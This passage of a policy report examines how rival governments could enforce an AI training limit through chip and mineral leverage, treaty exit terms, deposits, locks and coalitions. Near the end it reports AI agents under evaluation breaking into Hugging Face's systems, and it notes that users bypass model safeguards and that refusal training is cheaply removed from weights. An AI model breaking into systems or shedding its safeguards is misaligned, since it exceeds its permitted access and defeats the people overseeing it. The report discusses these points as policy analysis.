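| China | Rare earths, gallium, germanium, graphite | Weeks to months | Modest sales, and customers who look elsewhere |
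| European Union | Access for American goods and AI services | Months | Higher prices and American tariffs in return |
| Canada | Electricity and oil | Days | Lost revenue and American tariffs in return |
| Foreign investors | Money for American debt and companies | Days | A fall in the value of what they still own |

The chip supply chain looks like the strongest source of pressure. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which has drafted an agreement to halt work on superintelligence, notes that the Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes almost all AI processors in a couple of plants, which depend on ASML's machines. The team wants members to use their control of this supply chain to deny chips to countries that stay out. But its plan has the United States and China as early members, and using the same supply chain to pressure the United States would be much harder.

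Cutting off new chips would also leave the leading power with the chips it already has. If its compute would otherwise have doubled every six months, then after a year of a complete cutoff it would have a quarter of the compute it expected. But the cutoff would not stop a training run already under way. TSMC also makes some advanced chips in Arizona, where the US government could try to keep the plant running.

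Withholding ASML's machines would take even longer to have an effect, because a factory that cannot buy a new machine can keep using its old ones, although they need parts and servicing. ASML also depends on the United States, since its own plant in California makes the light sources for its most advanced machines. South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix are exposed to American pressure too, as they now need annual American licences for shipments of chipmaking tools, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*.

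Chinese minerals are the only item in the table that a government has recently used against the United States with clear effect, as the trade truce showed. China would also be the other main party to an AI agreement, so it would have the strongest reason to respond if the United States broke it. China could guarantee mineral supplies in the agreement and suspend them after a breach. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* describes a similar arrangement in the 2025 truce, under which China agreed to issue general licences for minerals to American users and their suppliers.

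Energy is a weaker tool because the United States produces so much of its own. In March 2025 the Canadian province of Ontario added a 25% surcharge to the electricity it sold to three American states. It suspended the surcharge a day later, after Trump threatened to double tariffs on Canadian steel and aluminium.

Financial losses seem to get this administration's attention. In April 2025 Trump paused most of his new tariffs for 90 days after a sharp fall in US government bond prices, and said he had been watching the bond market. But worried investors caused that fall, and no government was directing them. A state that sold some of its US bonds to apply pressure would reduce the value of the rest, so a threat to sell is not very believable.

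### Chips as a reward for compliance

The leading power can also use linkage. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, and it could offer access to chips in return for complying with a limit on AI.

The United States already sets conditions on China's access to some chips. In December 2025 Trump announced that China could buy Nvidia's H200 and similar chips, which are less advanced than the company's best. A January 2026 rule then replaced the presumption that officials would refuse a licence with case-by-case review. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, sellers must certify that there is enough supply in the United States, have the chips tested there by a third party, and check who will use them, including remotely. *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026)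 adds that chips entering the country for testing would presumably face a 25% tariff. None of these conditions concerns how China develops AI, but a negotiated deal could add ones that do, such as inspections of the data centres that receive the chips.

Other rules have become stricter. Guidance from May 2026 confirmed that companies with headquarters in China need a licence for these chips even at their sites abroad, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. Chinese companies could still rent chips in other people's data centres. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 aims to close that gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains its two main parts:

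- **Remote access:** exporters need a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.
- **Diversion:** exporters need a licence to send these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the user has its headquarters in the United States.

BIS (2026) says its new rule will stop companies from using remote computing to get around the limits on physical shipments. But rented computing would make a better reward than delivered chips, because a provider can cut off a customer within minutes, whereas chips already in China would stay there if the deal collapsed. Since the rule requires licences, Washington could in principle grant them while China complied and withdraw them after a breach.

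In Gan's example, the follower needed to face a 32% chance of detection. If rented chips were worth 0.5 to the follower while it complied, and it lost them when caught, the required chance would fall to 26%. The extra computing power could also help the follower cheat, so the provider would have to check what the follower was running on the chips.

China may not want the available US chips enough to make AI commitments in return for them. Treasury Secretary Bessent said in November 2026 that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said China had ordered few of them because it was building its own, though he thought its chipmakers were probably many years behind. Beijing might therefore want better chips than Washington is willing to sell.

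An offer of chips mainly gives the weaker party a reason to comply. It would restrain the United States only if American companies earned enough from the trade to lobby for keeping the agreement. The large MIRI proposal is more balanced because it would give all members access to supervised computing for beneficial uses, and the leading power could also lose access to other members' clusters. But a country that owns most of the world's compute would have little need for those clusters.

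### How linkage can backfire

If an AI limit depends on a trade deal, a dispute over soybeans can end the AI limit. Suppose each agreement independently has a 10% chance of a serious dispute in a given year. If a dispute in either one suspends both, the AI limit has a 19% chance of being suspended that year. Negotiators could write the agreements so that an AI breach stops the mineral supply but a trade dispute does not affect the AI limit, though an angry government may ignore that provision.

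Adding issues also makes an agreement harder to reach. *Issue Linkage* notes that governments may prefer narrower cooperation as more parties and issues are involved. Barrett adds that negotiators who expect penalties may weaken the rules to avoid triggering them. Threats of severe penalties are also less credible, and the penalties may start a trade war if the target considers them illegitimate.

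Each use of leverage encourages the target to find another supplier. In 2019 Japan tightened controls on three chipmaking chemicals sold to South Korea, and South Korean companies began developing other sources. China Focus argues that American export controls strengthened Beijing's resolve to become self-sufficient. It also reports that China's share of direct US imports fell by eight percentage points from 2017 to 2024 while total imports kept rising, as companies bought from Vietnam, Mexico and Taiwan instead. A threat should therefore remain effective longer if a government reserves it for serious breaches than if it uses it in every dispute.

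Allies may not dare to use their leverage. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan are the countries best able to stop the supply of chips, but they rely on the United States for defence, so they are among the least likely to try. The Netherlands also relies on the United States, through NATO, but has recently shown some willingness to resist. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would press allies to tighten their controls on chipmaking equipment for China or face American restrictions. The Dutch government called the bill's reach over ASML's sales unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*).

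The Dutch trade minister told parliament that he was working with Germany, France and the European Commission to stop the bill, according to *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times that cites Reuters and Bloomberg. He said that if the bill passed, he would ask Washington not to enforce it and would consider countermeasures with the EU. But the Dutch were defending sales by ASML, their most important technology company, whereas they would have to give up sales to punish an American breach of an AI limit.

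## Binding a government that may change its mind

If the United States agreed to limit AI training in early 2027, a new president would inherit the promise about two years later and might not want to keep it. The government that signed could also change its own mind once its AI was so powerful that it no longer feared other countries' response. Negotiators can use exit terms and domestic law to make withdrawal slower and more visible. They could also ask for deposits or technical locks that would still work after the agreement's signers had left office.

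### Why most treaties let states leave

States rarely make permanent commitments. Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, examined a random sample of international agreements and found that 70% had withdrawal clauses and 19% had escape clauses, which let a state temporarily suspend some duties without leaving. Some agreements had both, and only about 6% had neither clause and no end date. Koremenos also reports in *The Continent of International Law*, the book that contains this chapter, that the typical agreement expires after a set time, as do more than 80% of economic agreements.

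Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, describes a tradeoff in making treaties easy to leave. More states will join, and they may promise more, because each can get out if the deal goes badly. But their partners then have less reason to invest in complying. China would hesitate to shut down a chip factory for an agreement that Washington could leave the following month.

A ban on leaving would probably not keep a leading power in an agreement. Very few treaties have such a ban, and states have left treaties that had no exit clause when they wanted to badly enough. Indonesia, for example, left the United Nations in 1965, though it soon returned, and in 2005 the United States left a protocol that let the International Court of Justice hear disputes about consular rights.

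States rarely withdraw from treaties. Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, compared with 32,021 ratifications. Many of the withdrawals were routine, such as leaving an old convention when joining its replacement. But these figures are weak evidence about a treaty that limits the most important technology of its time, because states would be much more tempted than usual to leave it.

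### How much warning a notice period gives

A notice period gives other parties warning of a withdrawal while the departing state must still comply and inspectors still have access. The ABM Treaty required six months' notice. President George W. Bush gave it on 13 December 2001, so Russia had half a year to prepare before the United States left the treaty on 13 June 2002. Two days later, workers in Alaska broke ground on a site for interceptor missiles.

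In Gan's model, the agreement fails once others have less than 6.9 months to respond to a breakout. How much time a six-month notice period gives a rival depends on when the leading power starts training. If it obeys the limit until the notice runs out, the rival gets six months to prepare, plus however long the breakout takes. If it secretly starts training on the day it gives notice, a breakout that takes 6.9 months will finish about 27 days after the exit takes effect. A rival that needs two months to restart would be too late if it waited until the exit took effect.

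In that case, 12 months' notice would be worse than six, because the rival would have to keep its own programme paused for longer. A long notice period should therefore require the departing state to accept more frequent inspections and add no chips, while letting its rival hire staff and get idle chips ready from the first day. If inspectors find a breach during the notice period, the rival should be able to restart its programme at once.

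Longer withdrawal periods can also keep a country in a treaty until after an election. The Paris Agreement barred members from giving notice of withdrawal for its first three years, then required 12 months' notice. President Trump announced the US exit in June 2017, but it took effect only on 4 November 2020, the day after he lost the election (Huikuri 2023). President Biden rejoined, and the United States was out for 107 days. The second US exit took only a year because the three-year bar no longer applied.

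Helfer (2019), in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*, cites Koremenos's finding that negotiators tend to choose longer notice periods when states will be tempted to cheat, and longer initial bars on withdrawal when a government may later stop wanting what it promised. An agreement to limit AI would face both problems. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) describes a theory that long notice periods also attract members, because each has less reason to fear that another will suddenly leave.

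Governments have found several ways around notice periods:

- **Suspending first.** When the United States gave six months' notice under the INF Treaty in 2019, it also suspended its obligations immediately.
- **Saving up notice.** North Korea gave three months' notice under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993 and suspended it a day before it took effect. In 2003 it claimed that it had only one day left to wait.
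- **Leaving a parent treaty.** Any state that leaves the UN climate convention also leaves the Paris Agreement. Trump could have used this route in 2017 to get out within about a year.

The drafters of an AI agreement could block the last two ways out by requiring a state that cancels its withdrawal notice to serve the full notice period if it gives notice again, and by keeping the agreement separate from other treaties. Suspension is harder to prevent, because a state needs some right to respond when its partner cheats. The agreement could require a report from inspectors before any state suspends the main limit.

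### Reasons, end dates and temporary escapes

Most treaties let a state withdraw without giving a reason, but arms control treaties usually require one. Under the ABM Treaty, a state could withdraw if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. The United States therefore had to explain its withdrawal, but the clause could not prevent it, because each state was the only judge of whether its interests were in jeopardy.

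A narrower test for withdrawal would help if other consequences depended on it. An agreement could let a state leave an AI limit only after inspectors confirmed that another country had exceeded it. A leading power that left for any other reason would be in breach, and its rival could restart the restricted AI work or cut off mineral supplies without waiting for the notice period to end. The agreement could also stop a state from leaving while inspectors were investigating it, much as the Geneva Conventions bind a state that gives notice during a war until there is peace.

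*Article XV* of the draft treaty against superintelligence from If Anyone Builds It sets a far stricter exit rule. A state could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After it left, the remaining members could still act against it if they had credible evidence that it was developing superintelligence. This would solve the problem of open exit if anyone could enforce it, but a leading power that had decided to resume training would be unlikely to give up most of the world's AI chips first.

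If an agreement has a fixed end date, a government that has lost interest can wait for it to expire instead of breaking it. But cooperation may weaken as the date approaches, as it does before a known last step in an exchange. New START expired in February 2026. Automatic renewal would instead make continuation the default. An AI agreement could run for 12 months at a time and renew unless one side objected six months before the end, so a distracted or divided government would stay in by doing nothing. Gan finds that an agreement may stop holding after about 19 months, and short terms would also let the parties revise the monitoring before then.

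Escape clauses address a narrower problem, in which a government still wants an agreement but cannot live with one of its limits, perhaps because a country outside it is catching up. The naval treaty that Britain, France and the United States signed in London in 1936 allowed for this. Japan stayed out and refused to say what it was building, so in 1938 the three members raised their limit on battleships from 35,000 tons to 45,000. An AI agreement could likewise let both sides train a larger model if an outsider did so first. But the leading power would probably benefit more from a higher limit because it has more chips. The clause should therefore require proof of what the outsider did and set a maximum increase.

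### Who can take the United States out

A US president can make a binding international commitment in three main ways:

| Form | Who has to approve it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two thirds of the senators present | ABM Treaty, INF Treaty |
| Congressional-executive agreement | A majority in each house of Congress | SALT I interim agreement, the 2020 trade agreement with Canada and Mexico |
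| Sole executive agreement | Nobody but the president | The 1981 accords that ended the Iran hostage crisis |

Under a 1961 law, a president needs a treaty or an act of Congress to limit US armed forces or weapons in a militarily significant way. Lawyers could argue about whether that law covers a limit on AI training, which is mostly done by private companies. If it did, a president could not agree to the limit alone.

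The US Constitution sets out how to make a treaty but not how to leave one. When President Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan, a group of senators and other members of Congress sued him. The Supreme Court dismissed the case in 1979 without deciding who had the power to end a treaty. Helfer wrote in 2005 that, on the conventional view, a president may leave a treaty without Congress if the exit is valid under international law, though a legal scholar he quotes called the point highly controversial. A president can end a sole executive agreement at least as easily. It is less clear whether a president alone can end an agreement that both houses approved, because a president cannot repeal the law that puts it into effect.

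A large Senate majority does little to stop a later president from leaving a treaty. The Senate approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2 and the INF Treaty by 93 to 5, and presidents later withdrew from both without asking it. *The Breakdown of International Treaties* argues that treaties with overwhelming support have often proved fragile, while those that came out of intense disagreement have often lasted. If that is right, China should care less about the size of the vote than about who would fight to keep the agreement ten years later.

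Since December 2023, US law has barred a president from leaving NATO without the approval of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. It also bars the use of public money for a withdrawal. Congress could pass a similar law for an AI agreement, but nobody can be sure it would work. In 2019 Congress required 120 days' warning before a president gave notice to leave the Open Skies Treaty. The Trump administration gave notice in May 2020 without waiting, and the Justice Department later argued that the requirement was unconstitutional. A court might also refuse to hear a challenge, as the Supreme Court did when President Carter ended the US defense treaty with Taiwan.

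Congress could also write the training limit itself into US law. A treaty's rules can continue in domestic law after the treaty ends internationally, as Helfer (2018) discusses. American developers would have to obey the limit until Congress repealed it, even if a president left the agreement. The law could punish executives who ordered a banned training run and protect employees who reported one.

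Presidents also decide how vigorously to enforce a law. Congress voted in 2024 to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law, but Trump repeatedly ordered officials not to enforce it in 2025. A law would still give the other side early warning, because an order not to enforce an AI limit would be hard to keep secret if private companies were to act on it.

Secret government projects are harder for Congress to control. Patell and Guest point out that the Defense Department can restrict reports on its most sensitive programmes to a few members of Congress and their staff. They suggest ending that exception for weapons developed with AI. The same change would help enforce a training limit, since more people outside the administration would know about a secret military training run.

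### What a Chinese promise would bind

China's constitution gives the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the country's legislature, the power to ratify and abrogate treaties. In practice the Communist Party's leaders decide, and no independent court could overrule them. China abolished presidential term limits in 2018, so Xi Jinping could keep a promise for longer than any US president, but he could also drop it without persuading an opposition.

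China's negotiators may be unable to commit the rest of their government. Asia Society's mid-2026 analysis, *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, finds that the foreign and commerce ministries can take part in AI talks but cannot direct the military, the security services or the economic planners. China also has no agency with clear authority to assess the risks of frontier AI. The foreign ministry could agree to a training limit in good faith while a military laboratory continued training as before.

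The United States has a similar gap. Asia Society describes CAISI as the government's largest source of expertise in testing frontier models, but CAISI cannot stop a company from releasing one. The first official US-China talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, did not continue after the US administration changed. Asia Society says this was mainly because they relied on diplomats and White House staff instead of agencies with technical knowledge and authority.

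An agreement might last longer if both sides had to carry it out through permanent technical staff, who would keep their jobs after an election. China's planning agency and armed forces should also accept the limits in writing, backed by an order from Xi. These measures would not stop a determined leader from abandoning the agreement, but they would reduce the chance that it lapsed because nobody was responsible for it.

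### Costs that a later government would still feel

Patell and Guest study a harder version of the same problem. They ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Without such reassurance, a frightened rival might attack before the United States could do so.

In their model, the United States first sends a signal, such as a pledge or a payment. Its rival then decides whether to attack. If the rival holds back, the United States gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it. Patell and Guest compare four kinds of cost that could make the signal believable. In this invented example, an aggressive government would gain 10 by using its advantage, and the cost is 12:

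| Kind of cost | When the government pays | Result if it keeps its promise | Result if it breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands, such as a public pledge | Only if it breaks the promise | 0 | −2 |
| Sunk cost, such as mobilising troops | Now, whatever it does later | −12 | −2 |
| Instalment cost, such as maintaining a foreign base | Later, whatever it does | −12 | −2 |
| Reducible cost, such as a deposit | Now, but it gets the money back by keeping the promise | 0 | −2 |

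Sunk and instalment costs do not change the government's decision, because it bears the same cost of 12 either way and still gains 10 by breaking its promise. Other states also learn little about its intentions from these costs. An aggressive government has more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding an attack while it builds up its power, so it will accept at least as high a cost to look peaceful.

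Tying hands works only if the penalty for breaking the promise is at least as large as the gain. Patell and Guest doubt that reputational damage could ever be that large here. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit, and a decisive advantage could remove the consequences abroad. A public pledge from a leading power that already discounts its reputation would be weak from the start.

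Shifts in power and rapid economic growth can both make all of these costs less reliable. If AI raised the gain in the example from 10 to 100, a cost of 12 would no longer outweigh it. Rapid growth could make a sum that is huge today look trivial.

Intentions may also shift, because a restrained government may turn aggressive or lose an election to one that is. Suppose a rival would lose 20 units by attacking and 100 by being at the mercy of an aggressive United States. It will hold back only if it puts the chance of that shift at 20% or less. At 30%, its expected loss from waiting is 30, so it attacks, even if it completely trusts the current president. Patell and Guest suggest regular diplomatic contact to reassure rivals that intentions have not changed, though they accept that a government can offer such reassurance without meaning it.

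A *foreclosure guarantee* would make the forbidden action impossible rather than deter it. For example, the United States might build only AI systems that could not design certain weapons, or would refuse to. Patell and Guest consider this very hard to achieve. Developers cannot yet make AI refuse reliably, a rival would have to be sure that the United States had no secret systems, and a safe AI might help build a successor without the same restrictions.

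Their subject is restraint in using powerful AI, while a training limit would aim to stop either side from getting so far ahead. The gain from breaking a training limit should be smaller, at least in the early years, so a smaller loss might deter it. Sunk costs have the same weakness with a training limit. With the earlier payoffs of T = 5, C = 3 and R = 1, an honest government gains 2 by persuading its rival to pause, while one that cheats without being caught gains 4. A cheat would therefore pay any entrance fee that an honest government would.

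Both shifts also apply to AI agreements. If a leading power keeps adding chips during a pause, its gain from a breach grows each month, and elections can replace its leaders. Patell and Guest are more hopeful about cases where a rival is unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible or would last, because several imperfect measures together might then reassure the rival enough to wait.

### Deposits

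A deposit is the most promising of the four costs for a leading power that ignores its reputation, because the loss is material. Let D be the value of a deposit that a government loses if others catch its breakout in time. The minimum chance of catching it becomes

**q ≥ (T − C) / (T − R + D)**

For a leading power that expects to do well in a race (R = 2.5), the required chance was 80%. A deposit worth 2.5 would cut it to 40%. But if more powerful AI raised T from 5 to 20, the required chance would rise again, to 85%, so the deposit would have to grow as AI became more powerful.

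Hostile governments have used deposits before. To end the hostage crisis in 1981, the United States moved about $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into an account that Algeria's central bank controlled at the Bank of England. Algeria released the money once the 52 hostages had left Iran. President Carter had negotiated the accords, and President Reagan, who took office the day the hostages left, honoured them. This deposit covered a single exchange, whereas an AI limit would need one that stayed in place for years.

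If the United States got its deposit back on a fixed date, it could wait until then to break its promise. To avoid this, Patell and Guest propose depositing something the owner can keep using. The United States could house many of its AI chips in another country and use them over the internet. If the United States broke the agreement, the host could seize or destroy the chips.

China has only about a seventh as much AI compute as the United States, so the United States would have to keep about 86% of its chips abroad as a deposit for their loss to bring it down to China's level. A smaller deposit could still make a breach less attractive. A ban on bringing the chips home would also have to cover new chips, or the share abroad would shrink every month.

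The host would have to be willing to act against the leading power. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China restricted exports of the company's products, which carmakers needed, and the Dutch suspended their order within two months. Washington could put at least as much pressure on a host. Patell and Guest also warn that an aggressive United States might take its deposit back by force, although that would be harder if the host could destroy the chips immediately.

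Even a huge loss may not deter a government that wants something badly enough. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it had about $300 billion of central bank reserves in Western countries. It lost access to them within days and kept fighting. Russia had not formally pledged those reserves as a deposit and may not have expected to lose them, so an explicit threat might have worked better.

### Locks and shared control

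A technical lock could hold a later government without needing to change what it wants. Some of the parts already exist, but nobody has put them together to enforce an AI agreement between rivals:

| Device | What exists in 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Money held by a third party | Banks and past agreements between hostile states | A sum large enough to matter |
| Chips held abroad | Commercial data centres with remote users | A host with the right and the nerve to seize them |
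| Data centres under joint control | Two-key systems for nuclear weapons | An agreement to build or share a site |
| Penalties that start automatically | The UN sanctions mechanism for Iran | A trigger for AI that both sides trust |
| Limits built into chips | Early security features | Tamper-resistant limits, probably several years away |
| AI agents that follow treaties | A research proposal | Reliable AI and a way to verify it |

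Joint control would work like the dual-key system for the Thor nuclear missiles that the United States placed in Britain from 1958 to 1963. A British officer and an American officer each held a key, and a launch required both. At a shared data centre, two governments could each control part of the power supply or the codes that start a large training run. That would protect the shared site but would not stop a run elsewhere. The Thor system was also shared between allies, and either side could have overpowered the other's guards on its own territory.

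Patell and Guest note that the electronic locks on nuclear weapons stop individuals from using a weapon without authority, but do not restrain the armed forces as a whole. A lock for an AI agreement would have to bind the government that owns the chips. It would also have to cover replacement chips, since a country that can design new chips can leave the lock out.

Under the Iran nuclear deal, a participant could trigger the return of UN sanctions by reporting a serious breach. The sanctions came back unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a permanent member could not veto their return. Britain, France and Germany triggered the process in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. An AI agreement could likewise restore a rival's right to train models without a vote that the leading power could veto. Patell and Guest go further and imagine a switch that would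 cut the power to military data centres after a forbidden attack. A false alarm could then disable a country's defences, which would give an enemy a strong reason to cause one.

### AI agents that follow treaties

As AI takes over more research and military planning, a government might need AI's help to break a treaty. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes agents that would obey their government's instructions except when an action would violate a particular treaty. Governments would agree on the treaty's text and on how the agents should interpret it. Whoever was president, an agent could then refuse to help plan a training run larger than the treaty allowed.

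The proposal depends on technical, legal and political questions that its authors say are still open. Scale AI has marketed a military model, Defense Llama, as trained on material that includes the laws of war. But a model can learn a rule in training and still break it. Users still get AI systems to do things the developers tried to prevent, and anyone with access to a model's weights can cheaply remove much of its training to refuse.

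A rival would also need to know that the government was using the agreed agents and had no others. Checking this could be as intrusive as checking for secret training runs. If inspectors could verify it, treaty-following agents might stop officials from quietly committing a small breach, but they would do less to stop a president who openly left the agreement and ordered developers to retrain them.

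## Keeping an agreement going without the leading power

When the United States has left or refused an agreement, the other members have usually carried on without it, but doing so has seldom changed American behaviour. This matters little in some fields, such as trade, where a pact can still lower tariffs among the remaining countries. But a limit on frontier AI that doesn't cover the most advanced developer leaves most of the danger in place.

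### Five agreements without the United States

| Agreement | US position | Did the others stay? | Did they achieve the aim? | Did the US change course? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Signed, then rejected in 2001 | Mostly; Canada left in 2012 | Members met their targets, but world emissions rose | No |
| Landmine ban, 1997 | Never joined | Yes, until five European states gave notice in 2025 | Largely, until recent wars | Partly, and not for long |
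| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Left in 2020, rejoined in 2021, left in 2026 | Yes after the first exit | Not so far | Rejoined after an election, then left again |
| Trans-Pacific trade pact, 2016 | Withdrew in 2017 | Yes, all eleven | Yes, among themselves | No |
| Interim appeals at the World Trade Organization (WTO), 2020 | Never joined | Yes, and others joined | Only for disputes between members | No |

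The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only after countries that had produced 55% of industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990 ratified it. The United States had produced about 36%, so its refusal to ratify gave Russia, with 17%, something close to a veto. Russia ratified only after the European Union had agreed terms for Russia's entry to the WTO, and the protocol took effect in 2005. All 36 countries that took full part in the first round, from 2008 to 2012, met their targets, although nine had to buy emission credits. Eastern European countries met theirs easily because their heavy industry had collapsed after 1990. World emissions still rose by about a third between 1990 and 2010. When Canada pulled out, its environment minister argued that the treaty could not work without the United States and China.

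The trans-Pacific pact had a stricter condition for taking effect. Countries with 85% of the twelve signatories' combined output had to ratify it, and the United States had about 60%. After President Trump withdrew in January 2017, the other eleven had to write a new treaty, which took effect in December 2018. They suspended 22 provisions, many of which Washington had asked for, instead of deleting them, so that they could restore them if the United States came back. Britain joined in December 2024, but the United States has stayed out under presidents of both parties.

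Both cases show that conditions for entry into force can be risky. If an AI agreement could take effect only once countries with half the world's compute had joined, the United States could block it by not joining.

The interim appeal arrangement replaced the WTO appeals body that the United States had disabled. The EU, China, Canada and others set it up in April 2020, and by mid-2025 its members accounted for more than half of world trade. Arbitrators had decided only two appeals under it by then, perhaps because members settle more readily or just because few disputes got that far. The arrangement doesn't help a country in a dispute with the United States, which can still appeal a ruling to the WTO appeals body even though that body has no judges.

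No other country left the Paris Agreement after the first US exit, and the United States rejoined 30 days after President Biden applied. When the agreement was adopted, government policies put the world on course for 3 to 3.5°C of warming this century. In 2025 the UN Environment Programme put the figure at 2.8°C. Cheaper solar power accounts for some of the improvement, and 2.8°C is still far above the agreed goal of well below 2°C.

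Washington lost some influence by leaving. Inside Climate News' *Climate Cooperation Will Suffer as the U.S. Disengages From International Commitments* reports that leaving the underlying UN climate convention means giving up its seats on the convention's finance boards and any say over American money already in the funds. Germany's environment minister said that the United States had been alone in its position at the 2025 climate conference. In October 2026, Canada and the European Union repeated their commitment to the Paris goals in their *Joint Statement*.

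### When a dangerous neighbour stays outside

The landmine ban is the closest of the five to an AI limit, because it restricts something that members might need against a non-member. The United States, Russia and China never joined. The more than 160 countries that joined have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013, then rose above 6,000 in 2024. Myanmar and Syria, which are also outside the treaty, had the most casualties that year.

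The ban had some effect on American policy. In 2014 the United States promised not to use these mines outside the Korean peninsula. It dropped the promise in 2020, restored it in 2022, and sent mines to Ukraine in 2024.

Between June and August 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave in response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and all five were out by the end of February 2026. None had left over the American refusal to join, which was almost thirty years old. Members of an AI agreement might likewise tolerate for decades an outsider they trusted, but leave within months once they felt threatened by one.

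### Does a US exit turn the public against an agreement?

A US exit could also spread to other countries if their voters took it as a sign that the agreement was worthless. Political scientists Sabrina Arias and Lotem Bassan-Nygate describe a test of this in *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* (Good Authority, 2026).

They ran survey experiments on the Paris Agreement in two countries:

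- **United States, early January 2025.** Respondents read expert projections that the country would probably leave, would probably stay, or that the outcome was uncertain. The researchers questioned some of them again between 23 January and 27 February, after Trump had announced the exit.
- **Argentina.** Respondents read at random about a possible Argentine exit, about the US exit, or only some background on the agreement.

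In both the United States and Argentina, people who read that their own government might leave the Paris Agreement became less supportive of it. The effect was strongest among those politically close to Trump, and support among Republicans was 9.3 percentage points lower after the announcement than before it. Republicans who read that the United States would leave also became less supportive of international law. News of the US exit had a much weaker effect in Argentina, where it slightly reduced concern about climate change but did not meaningfully change support for the Paris Agreement, international law or other institutions.

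Arias and Bassan-Nygate conclude that a cascade of withdrawals is unlikely. The record of the Paris Agreement after 2017 supports this conclusion, but the survey alone is not enough to establish it. The survey covers the public in only one foreign country, and governments can leave a treaty for reasons that have little to do with opinion polls, as the five European states did. It also measured the 9.3-point fall over time without a comparison group that missed the news, so other events in those weeks may have contributed.

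For an AI agreement, the domestic finding may matter more than the foreign one, because a president who leaves the agreement also makes it less popular among the voters whose support would be needed to rejoin later.

### Why AI is harder than climate or trade

Every tonne of carbon left in the ground helps, no matter which country leaves it there. If countries that produce 40% of the world's emissions halve their own emissions, the global total falls by 20%, as long as production does not move elsewhere.

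The danger from frontier AI may not add up in this way. If the leading project has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and two weaker projects each have a 2% chance, the combined chance is 23.2%, and stopping both weaker projects would lower it only to 20%.

Such a coalition would also have few of the AI chips. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports figures from the UN's scientific panel on AI. By those figures, a training limit that covered every country except the United States and China would reach about 10% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. Adding China could raise the share to 25%, but China would then be pausing while its main rival advanced, which is the worst outcome for a player in the prisoner's dilemma.

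In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel's brief on the case, summarised in the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), warns that a local failure could spread across national borders. An agreement that left out the United States would not have bound OpenAI's American operations.

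The comparison is too pessimistic about some other dangers. Criminals can misuse weaker models, including ones anyone can download, and governments can reduce that risk at home without Washington's help.

### What a coalition can do anyway

The members' best source of leverage may be access to their markets. The EU already requires developers of the most capable AI models sold in its market to assess and reduce serious risks, and it can fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Most major developers have signed its voluntary code on how to comply. But Chatham House finds that other countries have not copied the EU's AI rules as many expected, and describes the code as highly contested and vulnerable to political pressure. The EU has also delayed its rules for high-risk uses of AI by 16 months.

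By setting conditions for selling in its countries, the coalition can get developers to accept testing and openness, but probably not a pause. For example, a hypothetical developer earns 100 a year, 25 of it in those countries. To keep that 25, it will comply with a testing rule that costs it 3, but it will leave the market if a training limit would cost it 40.

They also cover only products on sale. *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI They Cannot* (Bello, 2026) points out that developers often keep their most capable models unreleased, and argues that Canada and the EU should jointly demand visibility into them. The United States has a partial precedent in a June 2026 order, under which developers can voluntarily give the federal government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. A coalition could make similar access a condition of sale.

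Shared testing would help members that cannot afford to do much of their own. In 2023 Britain gave its new AI institute £100 million over two years, which Chatham House says is less than the major private laboratories spend in a week. Testers can examine an open model without permission, but they need the developer's cooperation to examine a closed one, and the US government can forbid that cooperation.

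The US government has already shown that it can cut off foreign access to American AI models. In June 2026, less than two weeks after Anthropic extended its Mythos model to institutions in fifteen partner countries, the government told the company to end all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, its more restricted public version. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reports that Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. A coalition could threaten to shut American models out of its market, but carrying out the threat would deprive its own companies of models they depended on.

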